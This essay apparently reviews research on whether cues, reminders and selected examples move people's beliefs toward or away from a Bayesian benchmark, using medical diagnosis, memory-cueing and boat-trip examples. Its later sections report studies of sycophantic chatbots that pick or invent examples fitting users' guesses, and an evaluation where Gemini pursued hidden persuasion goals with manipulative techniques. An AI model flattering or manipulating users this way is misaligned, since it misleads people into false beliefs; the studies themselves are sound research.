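Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis more often when it came first in a list of five than when it was the only one given, though one might expect the list to make them more critical of it. They adopted a wrong first entry in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and in 80% if the explanation was wrong too, compared with 25% and 31% for a single wrong diagnosis. But the formats also differed in how often GPT-4 was right. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

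How much the doctor already knows also matters. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial, from 2024, that found almost no benefit. Doctors with a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one.

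A doctor's accuracy is also different from the quality of her probabilities. If she names the right disease but is 99% sure of it when the evidence supports only 60%, she counts as accurate but is 39 points from the benchmark. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* measured both accuracy and confidence. The correct diagnosis was among the top five suggestions of 91% of students with a model and 47% of those without. Average confidence rose from 5.2 to 7.0 after students used the model, compared with 6.1 in the other group. Greater confidence was reasonable, since students with the model were right more often, but we can't tell from a rating whether it rose by the right amount. These students also took 505 seconds per case instead of 287, and a score like Callaway and colleagues' would count the extra time against the model.

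In these trials, the doctors and students got their hypotheses from the AI system. A system could instead prompt a doctor to name one or two plausible alternatives before it shows her its own. The experiments on explaining outcomes suggest this would help, and she would already have other diseases in mind if the system's first suggestion was wrong. But it wouldn't help with diseases she has never heard of, which include many of the thousands of rare ones.

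## Making favourable memories easier to recall

A speaker who leaves people to search their own memories can still influence what they find. Suppose a company that sells boat trips covers its ticket office with photographs of calm seas at sunset. The photographs remind a customer of pleasant trips more often than of trips when she was seasick, even though they contain no information about whether she would enjoy another one.

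In *Memory Manipulation*, the economist Benson Leung works out what this kind of cueing does to a listener who knows about it and corrects for it. His results are theoretical and don't show whether real people correct in this way.

The benchmark here is the posterior given everything stored in the listener's memory, including what she can't currently recall. The company shows everybody the same photographs, so they aren't evidence and don't change the benchmark.

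### A customer with one memory

Leung begins with a listener who knows she has exactly one relevant memory. For example, suppose boat trips suit half of all customers. A customer's one past trip had a 70% chance of being pleasant if boat trips suit her, and a 30% chance if they don't. The benchmark probability that boat trips suit her is then 70% after a pleasant trip and 30% after an unpleasant one.

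Without the photographs, she has a 60% chance of recalling her trip, whatever it was like. With them, the chance is 90% for a pleasant trip and 30% for an unpleasant one. Out of 1,000 customers, the average numbers are:

| Past trip | Benchmark | Recall it, no photographs | Forget it, no photographs | Recall it, photographs | Forget it, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 70% | 300 | 200 | 450 | 50 |
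| Unpleasant | 30% | 300 | 200 | 150 | 350 |

Customers who recall their trip give the benchmark answer. The other 400 know only that nothing came to mind. Without the photographs, forgetting is equally likely for both kinds of trip, so they answer 50%. Each is 20 points off the benchmark, so the expected squared error over all 1,000 customers is 0.4 × 0.2², or 0.016.

A customer who knows how the photographs affect recall can learn something from forgetting her trip. If boat trips suit her, the chance of forgetting is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 28%. If they don't, it is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 52%. By Bayes' rule, she should answer 28/(28 + 52), or 35%. That is five points too high for the 350 who forgot an unpleasant trip and 35 points too low for the 50 who forgot a pleasant one. The expected squared error falls to 0.007, so the biased cueing passes the criterion.

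The intervention also passes if we consider customers with pleasant memories and those with unpleasant ones separately. The average answer rises from 62% to 66.5% in the first group and falls from 38% to 33.5% in the second, and the squared error falls in both. The photographs fail only the person-by-person formulation, because a customer who forgets a pleasant trip despite them has a larger error than before.

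The more one-sided the cueing, the more she can infer from failing to recall a trip, even though the company is trying to mislead her. If the photographs made pleasant trips impossible to forget and unpleasant ones impossible to recall, she would know that any trip she couldn't recall had been unpleasant, and her error would be zero.

But one-sided cueing doesn't always help a listener who corrects for it. If the photographs raised recall of pleasant trips only to 65% while still cutting recall of unpleasant ones to 30%, the error would rise to 0.019, because she would lose more memories than she could make up for by reasoning about the gaps in her recall.

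### A customer who doesn't know about the cueing

Now suppose the customer doesn't know that the photographs affect her memory. If nothing comes to mind, she still answers 50%. The same number of customers forget as before, and each is still 20 points off, so the expected squared error stays at 0.016.

But the mistakes are no longer balanced. With the photographs, the number of customers who are too optimistic rises from 200 to 350, the number who are too pessimistic falls from 200 to 50, and the average answer rises from 50% to 56%. The squared error doesn't reflect this, because it counts a mistake in the company's favour the same as a mistake against it.

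So the verdict depends on what the customer knows. The same photographs, bringing back the same memories, more than halve the error of customers who correct for them but push those who don't towards buying.

We could detect the shift by calculating the error separately for each kind of memory. The error falls from 0.016 to 0.004 for uninformed customers with pleasant memories, but rises from 0.016 to 0.028 for those with unpleasant memories, who have good reason to complain.

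A milder version of the cueing is harder to judge. Suppose the photographs raise recall of pleasant trips to 90% but leave recall of unpleasant ones at 60%. The expected squared error falls to 0.010 even among uninformed customers, and it does not rise in the other group. But the average answer still goes up, to 53%, so the photographs have the same drawback as the open-air cinema's one-sided corrections.

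### Better judgments at a higher price

Even customers who correct perfectly can end up worse off, because the company may charge them more. Suppose a boat trip is worth £100 to a customer it suits and nothing to anyone else, and costs the company £20 to provide. A customer buys if the trip's expected value to her is at least the price.

| | No photographs | Photographs, customers correct |
|---|---|---|
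| Most profitable price | £50 | £70 |
| Share who buy | 70% | 45% |
| Profit per customer | £21.00 | £22.50 |
| Average benefit to customers | £6 | £0 |

The averages in the last two rows include customers who don't buy. With the photographs, customers make judgments closer to the benchmark but lose £6 each on average. People who forgot their trip would now pay only £35, so the company earns more by ignoring them and charging £70 to those who recall a pleasant trip.

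Leung proves a more general version of this for expensive products, under some further assumptions about memory and demand. If the price is high enough, only people who are nearly convinced will buy, and cueing increases their number. At some lower prices, cueing reduces sales. For example, if the company kept its price at £50, its sales would fall from 70% of customers to 45%.

His second application concerns a politician who can either show a voter his evidence or cue her memories, but not both. If the voter needs to be almost certain before she supports him, he reveals only his strongest evidence or none. Whether cueing helps the voter again depends on the baseline. It may improve her judgment compared with silence, but if the politician couldn't have cued her memories, he might have shown her the evidence.

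### The general formula

When the listener has more memories, she has to allow for an unknown number that she has forgotten. In Leung's model, she knows how likely she is to recall each kind of memory and how the number of memories varies between people, but not how many she has herself.

Let f₁(s) be the probability that a memory is of kind s if the claim is true, f₀(s) the same probability if it is false, and r(s) the chance of recalling such a memory. The chance of forgetting a memory is F₁ = Σ f₁(s)(1 − r(s)) if the claim is true, and F₀ = Σ f₀(s)(1 − r(s)) if it is false. In the one-memory example, F₁ is 28% and F₀ is 52%.

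If she recalls k memories, the likelihood of recalling exactly those when the claim is true is

L₁ = Π r(s) f₁(s) × E[C(n, k) × F₁ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The product runs over the recalled memories. The second part accounts for the forgotten ones. Here n is the unknown total, C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k memories out of n, and E averages over the possible values of n from k upwards. The likelihood L₀ for a false claim has the same form.

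If the claim starts at 50%, the odds in its favour are L₁/L₀. Taking logarithms gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ ln(f₁(s)/f₀(s)) + ln(E[C(n, k) F₁ⁿ⁻ᵏ] / E[C(n, k) F₀ⁿ⁻ᵏ])

The recall rates r(s) of the recalled memories cancel, so a memory counts the same however easily she recalled it. The first term adds up the recalled evidence. The second term corrects for what she may have forgotten. Cueing in favour of the claim makes this correction negative, because F₁ is then smaller than F₀.

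Because the listener applies Bayes' rule correctly, the average belief stays at 50% whatever the recall rates are. The claim is true for 35% of the listeners who end up 35% confident, and the same holds for every other level of confidence, so the average must equal the share of listeners for whom the claim is true, which is 50%. In the one-memory example, 45% of customers end up 70% confident, 15% end up 30% confident and 40% end up 35% confident, which averages 50%.

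For the same reason, such a listener's expected squared error equals the variance of the benchmark minus the variance of her answers:

E[(p − q)²] = Var(q) − Var(p)

Cueing therefore brings her closer to the benchmark if and only if it makes her answers more spread out. In the example, cueing raises the variance of her answers from 0.024 to 0.033, and the benchmark's variance is 0.040.

### Too few memories and too many

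The average belief stays at 50% only when it is taken over everyone. Leung shows that cueing moves people with few memories away from the claim and people with many memories towards it.

Suppose the number of past boat trips follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average of ten. The correction is then the same however many trips a customer recalls. With the earlier recall rates, it is −10 × (0.52 − 0.28), or −2.4. Each pleasant trip she recalls adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and each unpleasant one subtracts the same amount.

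A customer who has never been on a boat has a benchmark of 50%, which is also what she would say without the photographs. With them, she assumes she has forgotten several bad trips and concludes that there is only an 8% chance that boats suit her. The company has put her off boats and moved her estimate 42 points away from the benchmark.

A customer at the other extreme has been on 100 trips, and boats don't suit her. About 30 trips were pleasant and 70 unpleasant, so her benchmark is practically zero. Without the photographs, she recalls about 18 pleasant trips and 42 unpleasant ones and reaches the right conclusion. With them, she recalls about 27 pleasant trips and 21 unpleasant ones. The surplus of six pleasant trips adds 5.1 to her log odds, the correction subtracts 2.4, and she ends up 94% sure that boats suit her.

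This happens whenever the claim is false but the recalled evidence favours it on average. Of all her memories, 27% are pleasant and recalled (0.9 × 0.3) and 21% are unpleasant and recalled (0.3 × 0.7), so the more trips she has been on, the more certain she becomes of the false claim. The photographs can't make up for this by helping customers with 100 trips whom boats do suit, because those customers were already right. The cueing that passed with one memory therefore clearly fails with 100.

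This result depends on the customer thinking she has forgotten at most about five trips, when she has forgotten 52. If she knew that she had been on 100 trips, she would notice how many were missing and correctly conclude that boats don't suit her. And if trips really followed a Poisson distribution with an average of ten, practically nobody would have been on 100.

A different distribution can also reverse the result. Suppose the average is still ten, but the number of memories per person follows a geometric distribution, in which a few people have far more memories than the rest. If the customer recalled 48 trips, she would then infer that she had probably forgotten many others. The correction would grow from −2.4 to about −17, and she would reject the claim. Leung acknowledges that his results for people with many memories can fail under such distributions.

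The danger therefore seems greatest for experiences that people don't keep count of, such as conversations about immigration or encounters with a brand. Leung cites a field experiment by Lewis and Reiley in which people aged 65 and over made up 5% of a retailer's customers but accounted for 40% of the effect of its advertising on purchases. He suggests that they had more memories for the advertising to cue. This is weak support, because they differ from younger customers in many other ways.

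### Experiments with repeated stories

Laboratory experiments confirm that an uninformative cue can change beliefs by changing what people recall. In *Associative Memory and Belief Formation*, Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann (2020) asked people to estimate the value of 12 invented companies. Each company's value started at 100, rose by 10 with each piece of good news and fell by 10 with each piece of bad news. Every piece of news came with a picture and a story, such as one about a celebrity who had appeared in the company's advertisements. Each company had one story for all its good news and another for all its bad news.

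After 15 minutes of typing practice, people saw at most one more piece of news about each company and estimated its value again. Enke and colleagues knew everything each person had seen, so they could calculate the full-memory benchmark exactly. People gave the latest news 10% too much weight on average, because its story reminded them of earlier news of the same kind. The effect disappeared when no story appeared twice, and also when the experimenters reminded people of their own first estimates. When good news came with a story that had earlier come with bad news, people gave the good news too little weight.

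Enke and colleagues estimate that a matching story raised the chance of recalling a piece of news by half, or 30 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 60% to about 90%. We can use these rates to apply the posterior criterion. Suppose someone has seen three pieces of news about a company and then sees a good one:

| Earlier news | Correct value | Average estimate, new story | Average estimate, repeated story |
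|---|---|---|---|
| Three good | 140 | 128 | 137 |
| Two good, one bad | 120 | 116 | 122 |
| One good, two bad | 100 | 104 | 107 |
| Three bad | 80 | 92 | 92 |

The repeated story brings the average estimate closer to the correct value in the first two rows and takes it further away in the third. If good and bad news are equally likely, the expected squared error over all four rows, including the scatter around each average, falls from 120 to about 89. But the average estimate rises from the correct value of 110 to 114.5. As with the milder photographs, people's estimates are more accurate overall but too high on average. These recall rates would produce somewhat more overreaction than people showed, so the true shift is probably smaller.

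The recall rates also suggest that the milder photographs are more realistic. *Associative Memory and Belief Formation* (Enke, Schwerter and Zimmermann, 2022) reports a later version of the study, in which 100 people judged whether each of 14 companies was good or bad. They gave the latest news about 80% more weight when its story matched that of at least one earlier item. A separate group of 70 people reported which news they remembered. A repeated story helped them recall matching news but had no clear effect on their recall of other news.

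Other experiments have found that cues can affect memories they don't match. In *Memory and Representativeness* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2019), people looked at two groups of images in different colours. Different cues about the same images led to different probability judgments, apparently because some memories interfered with the recall of others. *Memory and Probability* (Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues, 2023) uses similarity and interference to explain why people overestimate unlikely events when something cues them and neglect them otherwise. If pleasant memories interfere with the recall of unpleasant ones, the company could suppress memories of seasickness without targeting them directly.

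### Do people correct for cueing?

The evidence suggests that people often don't correct for distortions in what they remember. In the 2022 study, some participants bet on the companies in groups of three. They could have bet less if they distrusted their memories, but repeated stories distorted market prices about as much as they distorted beliefs. In *Investor Memory* (Gödker, Jiao and Smeets, 2024), people remembered good results from investments they had chosen better than bad ones. They became too optimistic and reinvested too much, although nobody was trying to manipulate them.

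Investors' memories are also a problem for Leung's baseline, because he assumes that recall starts out balanced. If customers already recalled pleasant trips 90% of the time and unpleasant ones 30% of the time, a speaker who evened out the rates at 60% would bring an uninformed average back from 56% to 50%. The squared error would stay at 0.016, so it would not reflect this correction.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024), in *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, analyse people who treat the experiences they remember as the only ones they had. If such people recall all experiences equally well, forgetting doesn't distort their beliefs in the long run. If they recall some experiences better than others, more experience won't remove the distortion. Suppose a customer has no fixed idea of how often boat trips go well, and 30% of hers were pleasant. With the photographs, she would recall 90% of the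 pleasant trips and 30% of the others. Pleasant trips would then make up 56% of those she recalls (0.27/0.48), and she would eventually believe that 56% of trips are pleasant.

People sometimes draw conclusions from a failure to recall. *Explaining the forgetting bias effect on value judgments* reports that people seem to judge forgotten words as less valuable because they believe that valuable information is easier to remember. Leung also points to experiments in which people who had difficulty thinking of examples took this as a sign that there were few. He cites a meta-analysis of 263 studies which found that this effect reverses among experts and people with firm attitudes, as his model would predict for people with many memories. But people can treat forgetting as informative without knowing that a speaker has changed their chances of recall, or by how much.

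She doesn't need to know exactly. If an uninformed customer with one memory would answer 50% after forgetting her trip and a perfect reasoner would answer 35%, anyone who answers between 20% and 50% has a smaller expected squared error with the photographs than without them. A customer who corrects halfway, to 42.5%, has an error of about 0.009, although customers like her still answer three percentage points too high on average.

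A consumer group could therefore help by telling customers what the photographs do, but the warning has to be true. If customers believed it in an office with no photographs, those who forgot their trip would answer 35% for no good reason. Their average answer would fall to 44%, and the expected squared error would rise from 0.016 to 0.025.

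## A chatbot that returns examples fitting the user's guess

The boat-trip customer who didn't know about the photographs went wrong because she misunderstood why some memories hadn't come to mind. A reasoner with unlimited time can similarly misunderstand why someone gave her particular evidence. If she thinks a speaker picked his examples at random when he picked them to fit her guess, they will mislead her even if she applies Bayes' rule perfectly.

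Chatbots based on language models are a likely source of such examples because they tend to be sycophantic, going along with whatever the user seems to believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, distinguish sycophancy from hallucination, in which a chatbot makes things up. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead a user with true examples just by how it selects them.

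### Why the average belief doesn't move

Batista and Griffiths analyse a conversation in four steps:

1. The user has seen some data d₀ and holds the correct posterior p(h | d₀).
2. She draws one hypothesis h* from that posterior and tells the chatbot about it.
3. The chatbot returns an example d₁, drawn as if h* were true.
4. She takes d₁ for a random example from the world and updates by Bayes' rule.

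For example, suppose users have to find the rule behind some number triples and have seen 2-4-6. Only two rules are possible, "even numbers that go up by two" (the narrow rule) and "even numbers" (the broad rule), and the users give the narrow one 80%. Under the broad rule, one triple in ten happens to go up by two. Out of 1,000 users, the average numbers are:

| Stated guess | Users | See a triple that goes up by two | See another even triple |
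|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Broad rule | 200 | 20 | 180 |

The 820 users in the third column raise their confidence in the narrow rule to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 97.6%. The other 180 lower theirs to zero. The average confidence is 0.82 × 97.6%, which is still 80%.

This holds for any set of hypotheses. Averaged over the guesses users state and the examples they get back, the new probability of h is

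Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)] × Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀)

where the outer sum runs over the possible examples d₁. The last sum equals the denominator, so they cancel and leave Σ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀), which is p(h | d₀). In the example, users who expect random triples expect 82% of them to go up by two, and 82% of them do. Nothing surprises them as a group, so the group learns nothing.

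Individual users still become more certain. If the conversations continue, about 80% of users end up certain of the narrow rule and 20% certain of the broad one, whichever rule is true. Random examples would work much better. If the broad rule is true, nine users in ten would immediately see a triple that rules out the narrow rule, and average confidence in the narrow rule would fall from 80% to just under 10%.

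The result about the average depends on step 2. If all 1,000 users stated the hypothesis they thought most likely, they would all name the narrow rule and see a triple that fits it. The average would then rise to 97.6%, and the chatbot would mislead the group as a whole as well as its individual members.

### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a task that Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason found that people mostly test number triples that fit their current guess, so they rarely discover that the guess is too narrow. A sycophantic chatbot likewise supplies triples that fit the user's guess.

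The true rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6, and the later ones came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, which had different instructions in each of five groups.

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
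| Random even sequences from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sequences that break the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Enthusiastic praise, no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | Plotted without a number |
| Sequences that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as those with the default chatbot, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.2 to 34.0), though this comparison was exploratory. Batista and Griffiths had planned to compare sequences that fit the guess with sequences that break it, and the difference in discovery between those two was not significant (p = 0.14). People with the default chatbot did worse than those with the chatbot that broke their guesses, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043, one-sided).

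They also conclude that the default chatbot was equivalent to the one told to confirm guesses. For discovery rates, "equivalent" meant within 11.9 percentage points. That margin is wide for rates of 6% and 8%, and it is larger than the 8.2-point difference they count as a real effect in another comparison.

The results for confidence are clearer. Even among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the sequences fitted their guesses and fell by 15.8 when the sequences did not fit them. Ratings can't go below zero, so the group shown random sequences must have started at an average of at least 57. If the default group started at about the same level, it ended at 62 or higher, although only 6% of its members were right.

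We can't tell from this exactly how overconfident people were relative to the ideal posterior. They often changed their guess between rounds, so their first and last ratings may be about different hypotheses. The ideal posterior also depends on how likely other rules were to begin with, and a perfect reasoner might have favoured a narrower rule after 2-4-6.

Dropout differed between groups. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of people shown random sequences but only 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. If confused people were more likely to drop out, random sequences would look more helpful than they were. But even if a fifth of the random-sequence group had dropped out before the last guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the group's discovery rate would still be about 24%.

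If a sequence obeys the true rule but doesn't fit the user's guess, the guess is wrong, no matter why the chatbot chose that sequence. But a sequence that fits the guess supports it only if the chatbot might have shown one that didn't. Misunderstanding how the chatbot chooses examples therefore does the most harm when the examples fit the guess.

### Simulated users who suspect flattery

A user might protect herself by suspecting that the chatbot is flattering her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulations. The simulated user starts with 50% confidence in each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion drawn from her current beliefs. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth,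 and reports one.

With probability π, the chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two facts at random. Vaccines are safe, and a "catastrophic delusional spiral" occurs if she becomes at least 99% sure that they are dangerous. A user who assumes the reports are chosen at random multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 1.5 after each report of danger and divides them by 1.5 after each report of safety, so she reaches 99% once she has heard 12 more reports of danger than of safety.

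Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of flattery, π. Fewer than 1% of users spiraled with an impartial chatbot, compared with half under constant flattery. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. A chatbot that made things up at random caused fewer spirals than one that made up what the user wanted to hear.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. Suppose the user says vaccines are dangerous. A random fact supports her 40% of the time. When the chatbot flatters her, it chooses between two facts, so it can support her unless both point to safety. That happens 36% of the time, so 64% of flattering replies give her a true fact in favour of danger. Once she is nearly sure of the danger, a chatbot that flatters in more than about 42% of its replies will, on average, strengthen her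 belief.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew how the chatbot worked, but not how often it flattered. These users started with all values of π equally likely and updated their beliefs about π and vaccines together. They spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values of π, the flattery became obvious and they learned to ignore it. Informed users spiralled more often when the chatbot could report only true facts than when it could make facts up, perhaps because selective truths leave fewer signs of flattery.

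Someone who starts at 50% and has the right model of the chatbot can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most once in 99 conversations, because evidence that misleading can't turn up more often. For the informed users, this limit applies to the average over levels of flattery, so the risk can be higher at some levels if it is lower at others.

Real users may do worse than the simulated ones. Chandra and colleagues describe two men who continued to spiral even after they suspected their chatbots of flattering them. Real chatbots also do more than choose facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the conversations it analysed attributed grand significance to the user. The simulations leave out the emotional effect of such messages.

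### Two benchmarks with opposite verdicts

Whether the chatbot passes the posterior criterion depends on what the benchmark reasoner knows about how the chatbot selects examples. We compare two such reasoners in the case with 1,000 users. One assumes the examples are random, and the other knows that the chatbot drew them to fit the user's guess.

| Example | Share of users | Confidence in the narrow rule | Benchmark if examples are random | Benchmark if examples fit the guess |
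|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes up by two | 82% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 80% |
| Another even triple | 18% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

The second reasoner stays at 80% because the chatbot would have answered that guess the same way whatever the true rule was. The expected squared error falls from 0.14 to zero by the first benchmark, so the chatbot passes, but rises from zero to 0.14 by the second, so the chatbot fails.

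The first benchmark is too lenient. Any speaker who successfully hid how he selected his evidence would pass, since the benchmark would contain the same mistake as the listener's reasoning. The second may be too strict on a speaker who doesn't know about the selection either, such as a teacher who passes on a chatbot's examples in good faith. It also relies on a fact the user may have been unable to learn, although the benchmark posterior otherwise leaves out evidence she hasn't seen.

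A compromise is to give the benchmark reasoner the probability of flattery that the user's own evidence supports. Take a user who states the narrow rule and sees a triple that goes up by two. If the probability that the chatbot picks examples to fit her guess is s, and it otherwise picks at random, the benchmark is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (0.1 + 0.9s))

With s = 50%, this comes to 88%. The chatbot then moves her from 8 points too low to 10 points too high, so it fails. It would pass if s were below about 45%. Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found sycophancy rates of roughly 50% to 70% in leading models, but it used medical and mathematical questions, and the rate for number triples might be different.

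*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in the reverse case, where a user's claim changes a model's answer. If we knew the model's initial confidence and exactly how informative the user was, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the answer should move. Without knowing how informative the user was, it is hard to tell excessive agreement from a reasonable response to a correction.

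Under this compromise, the judgment of Chandra and colleagues' informed user always equals the benchmark posterior, given her initial uncertainty about π. If she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, this counts as bad luck under the posterior criterion, even though she would have been less likely to reach that belief with an impartial chatbot. To count it as harm, we would have to compare how often the two chatbots lead people to a false belief.

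The experiment's confirming chatbot was also slightly more informative than the one in the derivation, because its sequences had to obey the true rule. Someone who guessed "goes up by two" would see only even triples. If her guess were the whole rule, half of the triples should start with an odd number, so two even triples in a row would have a 25% chance. A perfect reasoner who knew how the chatbot worked could therefore learn something from the absence of odd triples.

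### When naming a possibility is evidence

Speakers select what to mention, too, which is why a remark from a colleague who had seen the X-ray changed the doctor's benchmark. In general, when a speaker names hypothesis h, Bayes' rule multiplies its odds by

P(he names it | h is true) / P(he names it | h is false)

If this ratio is one, the speaker was equally likely to name h whether or not it was true, and a reminder changes only what the listener samples.

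Franke and de Jager, in *The Relevance of Awareness*, describe a baker, Bob, who is about to make Alice a chocolate cake. She says the eggs might be off, which hadn't occurred to him. Bob can reason that Alice would mention this only if it might change his plans. Here, a cake Alice likes is worth 1 to Bob, using rotten eggs is worth -5, and doing nothing is worth 0. If he is sure she likes chocolate cake, he should give up baking only if the probability that the eggs are off is above 1/6. He can therefore infer that Alice puts the probability above 1/6, and if she knows more about the eggs than he does, he should raise his own.

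But Alice might also mention something because she doesn't know whether Bob has considered it. When she suggests shortbread instead, she asks whether it will set off his allergies. Bob knows he is allergic only to nuts, so her question doesn't change his plans. He also learns little about the danger from her question, because she asked it when she was unsure whether he had thought of his allergies.

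Questions can work in the same way. Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982), in *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, argue that people who hear a leading question may infer that the questioner had evidence for its premise. Bridgers and co-authors model how a child might change her mind just because an adult who should know the answer asks the same question again. Both ideas apply to the colleague who asks the doctor "What else might it be?" Suppose he has seen the test results, and he always asks this when she is wrong but only half the time when she is right. The benchmark for a cold then falls from 71% to about 56%, even though he hasn't named a disease.

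The wording of a description can also be informative. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. For example, "75% lean" and "25% fat" describe the same beef, but a shop may be more likely to say "lean" when the meat is leaner than usual. This could explain why the wording affects shoppers' judgments. Leong (2017) contrasts this explanation with the view that such wording merely makes people think of favourable evidence first. If the first explanation is right, some of the effect is reasonable.

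Few everyday reminders are therefore pure sampling interventions. A nurse who reads the same checklist to every patient comes close, unlike a friend who interrupts to mention one disease. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling some participants that a computer picked the example at random. Any remaining change in their judgments would be easier to attribute to sampling.

### What an evaluation of manipulation measures

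Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* shows what data a large test of influence currently collects. The study included 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one condition, researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

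The researchers scored the process and the outcome separately. For the process, another language model checked the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it wasn't. For the outcome, the researchers measured whether people's answers moved towards the model's goal and whether they then acted accordingly, for example by agreeing to sign a petition.

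Using a greater number of manipulative techniques often didn't produce more change. For public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less movement towards the model's goal. Counting techniques is therefore a poor substitute for measuring effects on people.

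Neither score measures closeness to a posterior. Someone who moves from 20 to 60, toward the model's goal, counts as persuaded whether the evidence supports 10 or 90. The data include each person's answer on a 0–100 scale before and after the conversation, but these answers can't serve as p₀ and p₁ because they aren't probabilities. The policy answers express support and the supplement answers express preferences, so neither has a benchmark posterior.

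The investment task comes closest. Participants divided a sum between two funds to maximize their profit over five years. In the British and American versions, the safer fund might gain about 8% in a good year and lose about 2% in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose 25% or more. The descriptions don't give the probability of a good year. If both funds have a good year with probability g, and 25% is the riskier fund's typical gain or loss, their expected returns are 10g − 2 and 50g − 25 per cent. The riskier fund then has the higher expected return only if g is above 57.5%, so a model that persuades someone to choose it could be helping or harming her.

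If the researchers stated the probability of a good year, they could score her allocation by its expected loss. To apply the posterior criterion, they would also have to ask her for a probability, such as the chance that the riskier fund ends the five years ahead. They would need a group that received no further information too, because the cards in the control condition were themselves an attempt to persuade.

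## A new suspect nobody had considered

The number-rule example allowed users only two rules to choose from, and in the cough example an invented data set determined which diseases the patient could have. Most real questions come without such a list, so somebody has to decide which possibilities the benchmark reasoner considers.

Suppose a painting has disappeared from a museum's locked storeroom. An investigator thinks there is a 60% chance that the curator took it and a 40% chance that the night guard did. A colleague then points out that the technician who installed the alarm could have taken it. The colleague brings up alarm technicians in every burglary case, so the remark isn't evidence about this one. The investigator gives the technician 25% and lowers the other two probabilities in proportion.

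| | Curator | Guard | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her belief before the remark | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Her belief after the remark | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| Benchmark with two suspects | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Benchmark with three suspects | 30% | 20% | 50% |

We can measure the distance between two rows by counting the percentage points that would have to move from one suspect to another to make the rows match. The remark fails by the two-suspect benchmark because it takes her from exactly right to 25 points off. It passes by the three-suspect benchmark because it cuts her distance from 50 points to 25.

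The pass doesn't depend on the technician's share being exactly 50%. Let p be the probability she gives him and r the probability the benchmark gives him, and suppose her ratio between the curator and the guard is correct. Her distance is r before the remark and |p − r| after it, so the remark passes if

p < 2r

With p at 25%, the intervention passes whenever the benchmark gives the technician more than 12.5%. Squared error gives the same condition. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is as lenient as it was with the marquee salesman, since the colleague's intervention would pass even if it made her 99% sure of the technician.

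### What the benchmark reasoner can think of

Since the benchmark reasoner has unlimited time, her hypothesis space could contain every hypothesis the investigator could form from her existing concepts. The investigator knows that somebody installs alarms, so she would eventually have thought of the technician. Under this choice of hypothesis space, the technician is like the tuberculosis that the doctor overlooked.

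But with unlimited time she would also think of the curator's secret twin and a hypnotist who controlled the guard, and she has never formed a prior for either of them. It is also unclear where her concepts end. Suppose the thief copied a key card by recording its radio signal, a method she has never heard of, though she knows what radios and recordings are. If that knowledge is enough for her to invent the idea, she could invent almost any hypothesis. If it isn't, the benchmark leaves out card copying, and a colleague who tells her about it moves her away from the benchmark, so his helpful remark fails the test.

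We could use the speaker's concepts instead, which would give an expert credit for mentioning card copying. But a trainee who read the same question from a checklist without understanding it would fail. Worse, a speaker who had never thought of the guard could talk the investigator out of suspecting the guard and still pass, because the benchmark would not include him. Combining both people's concepts avoids this second problem, but the verdict on a remark would still depend on who made it.

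### Every hypothesis a computer could express

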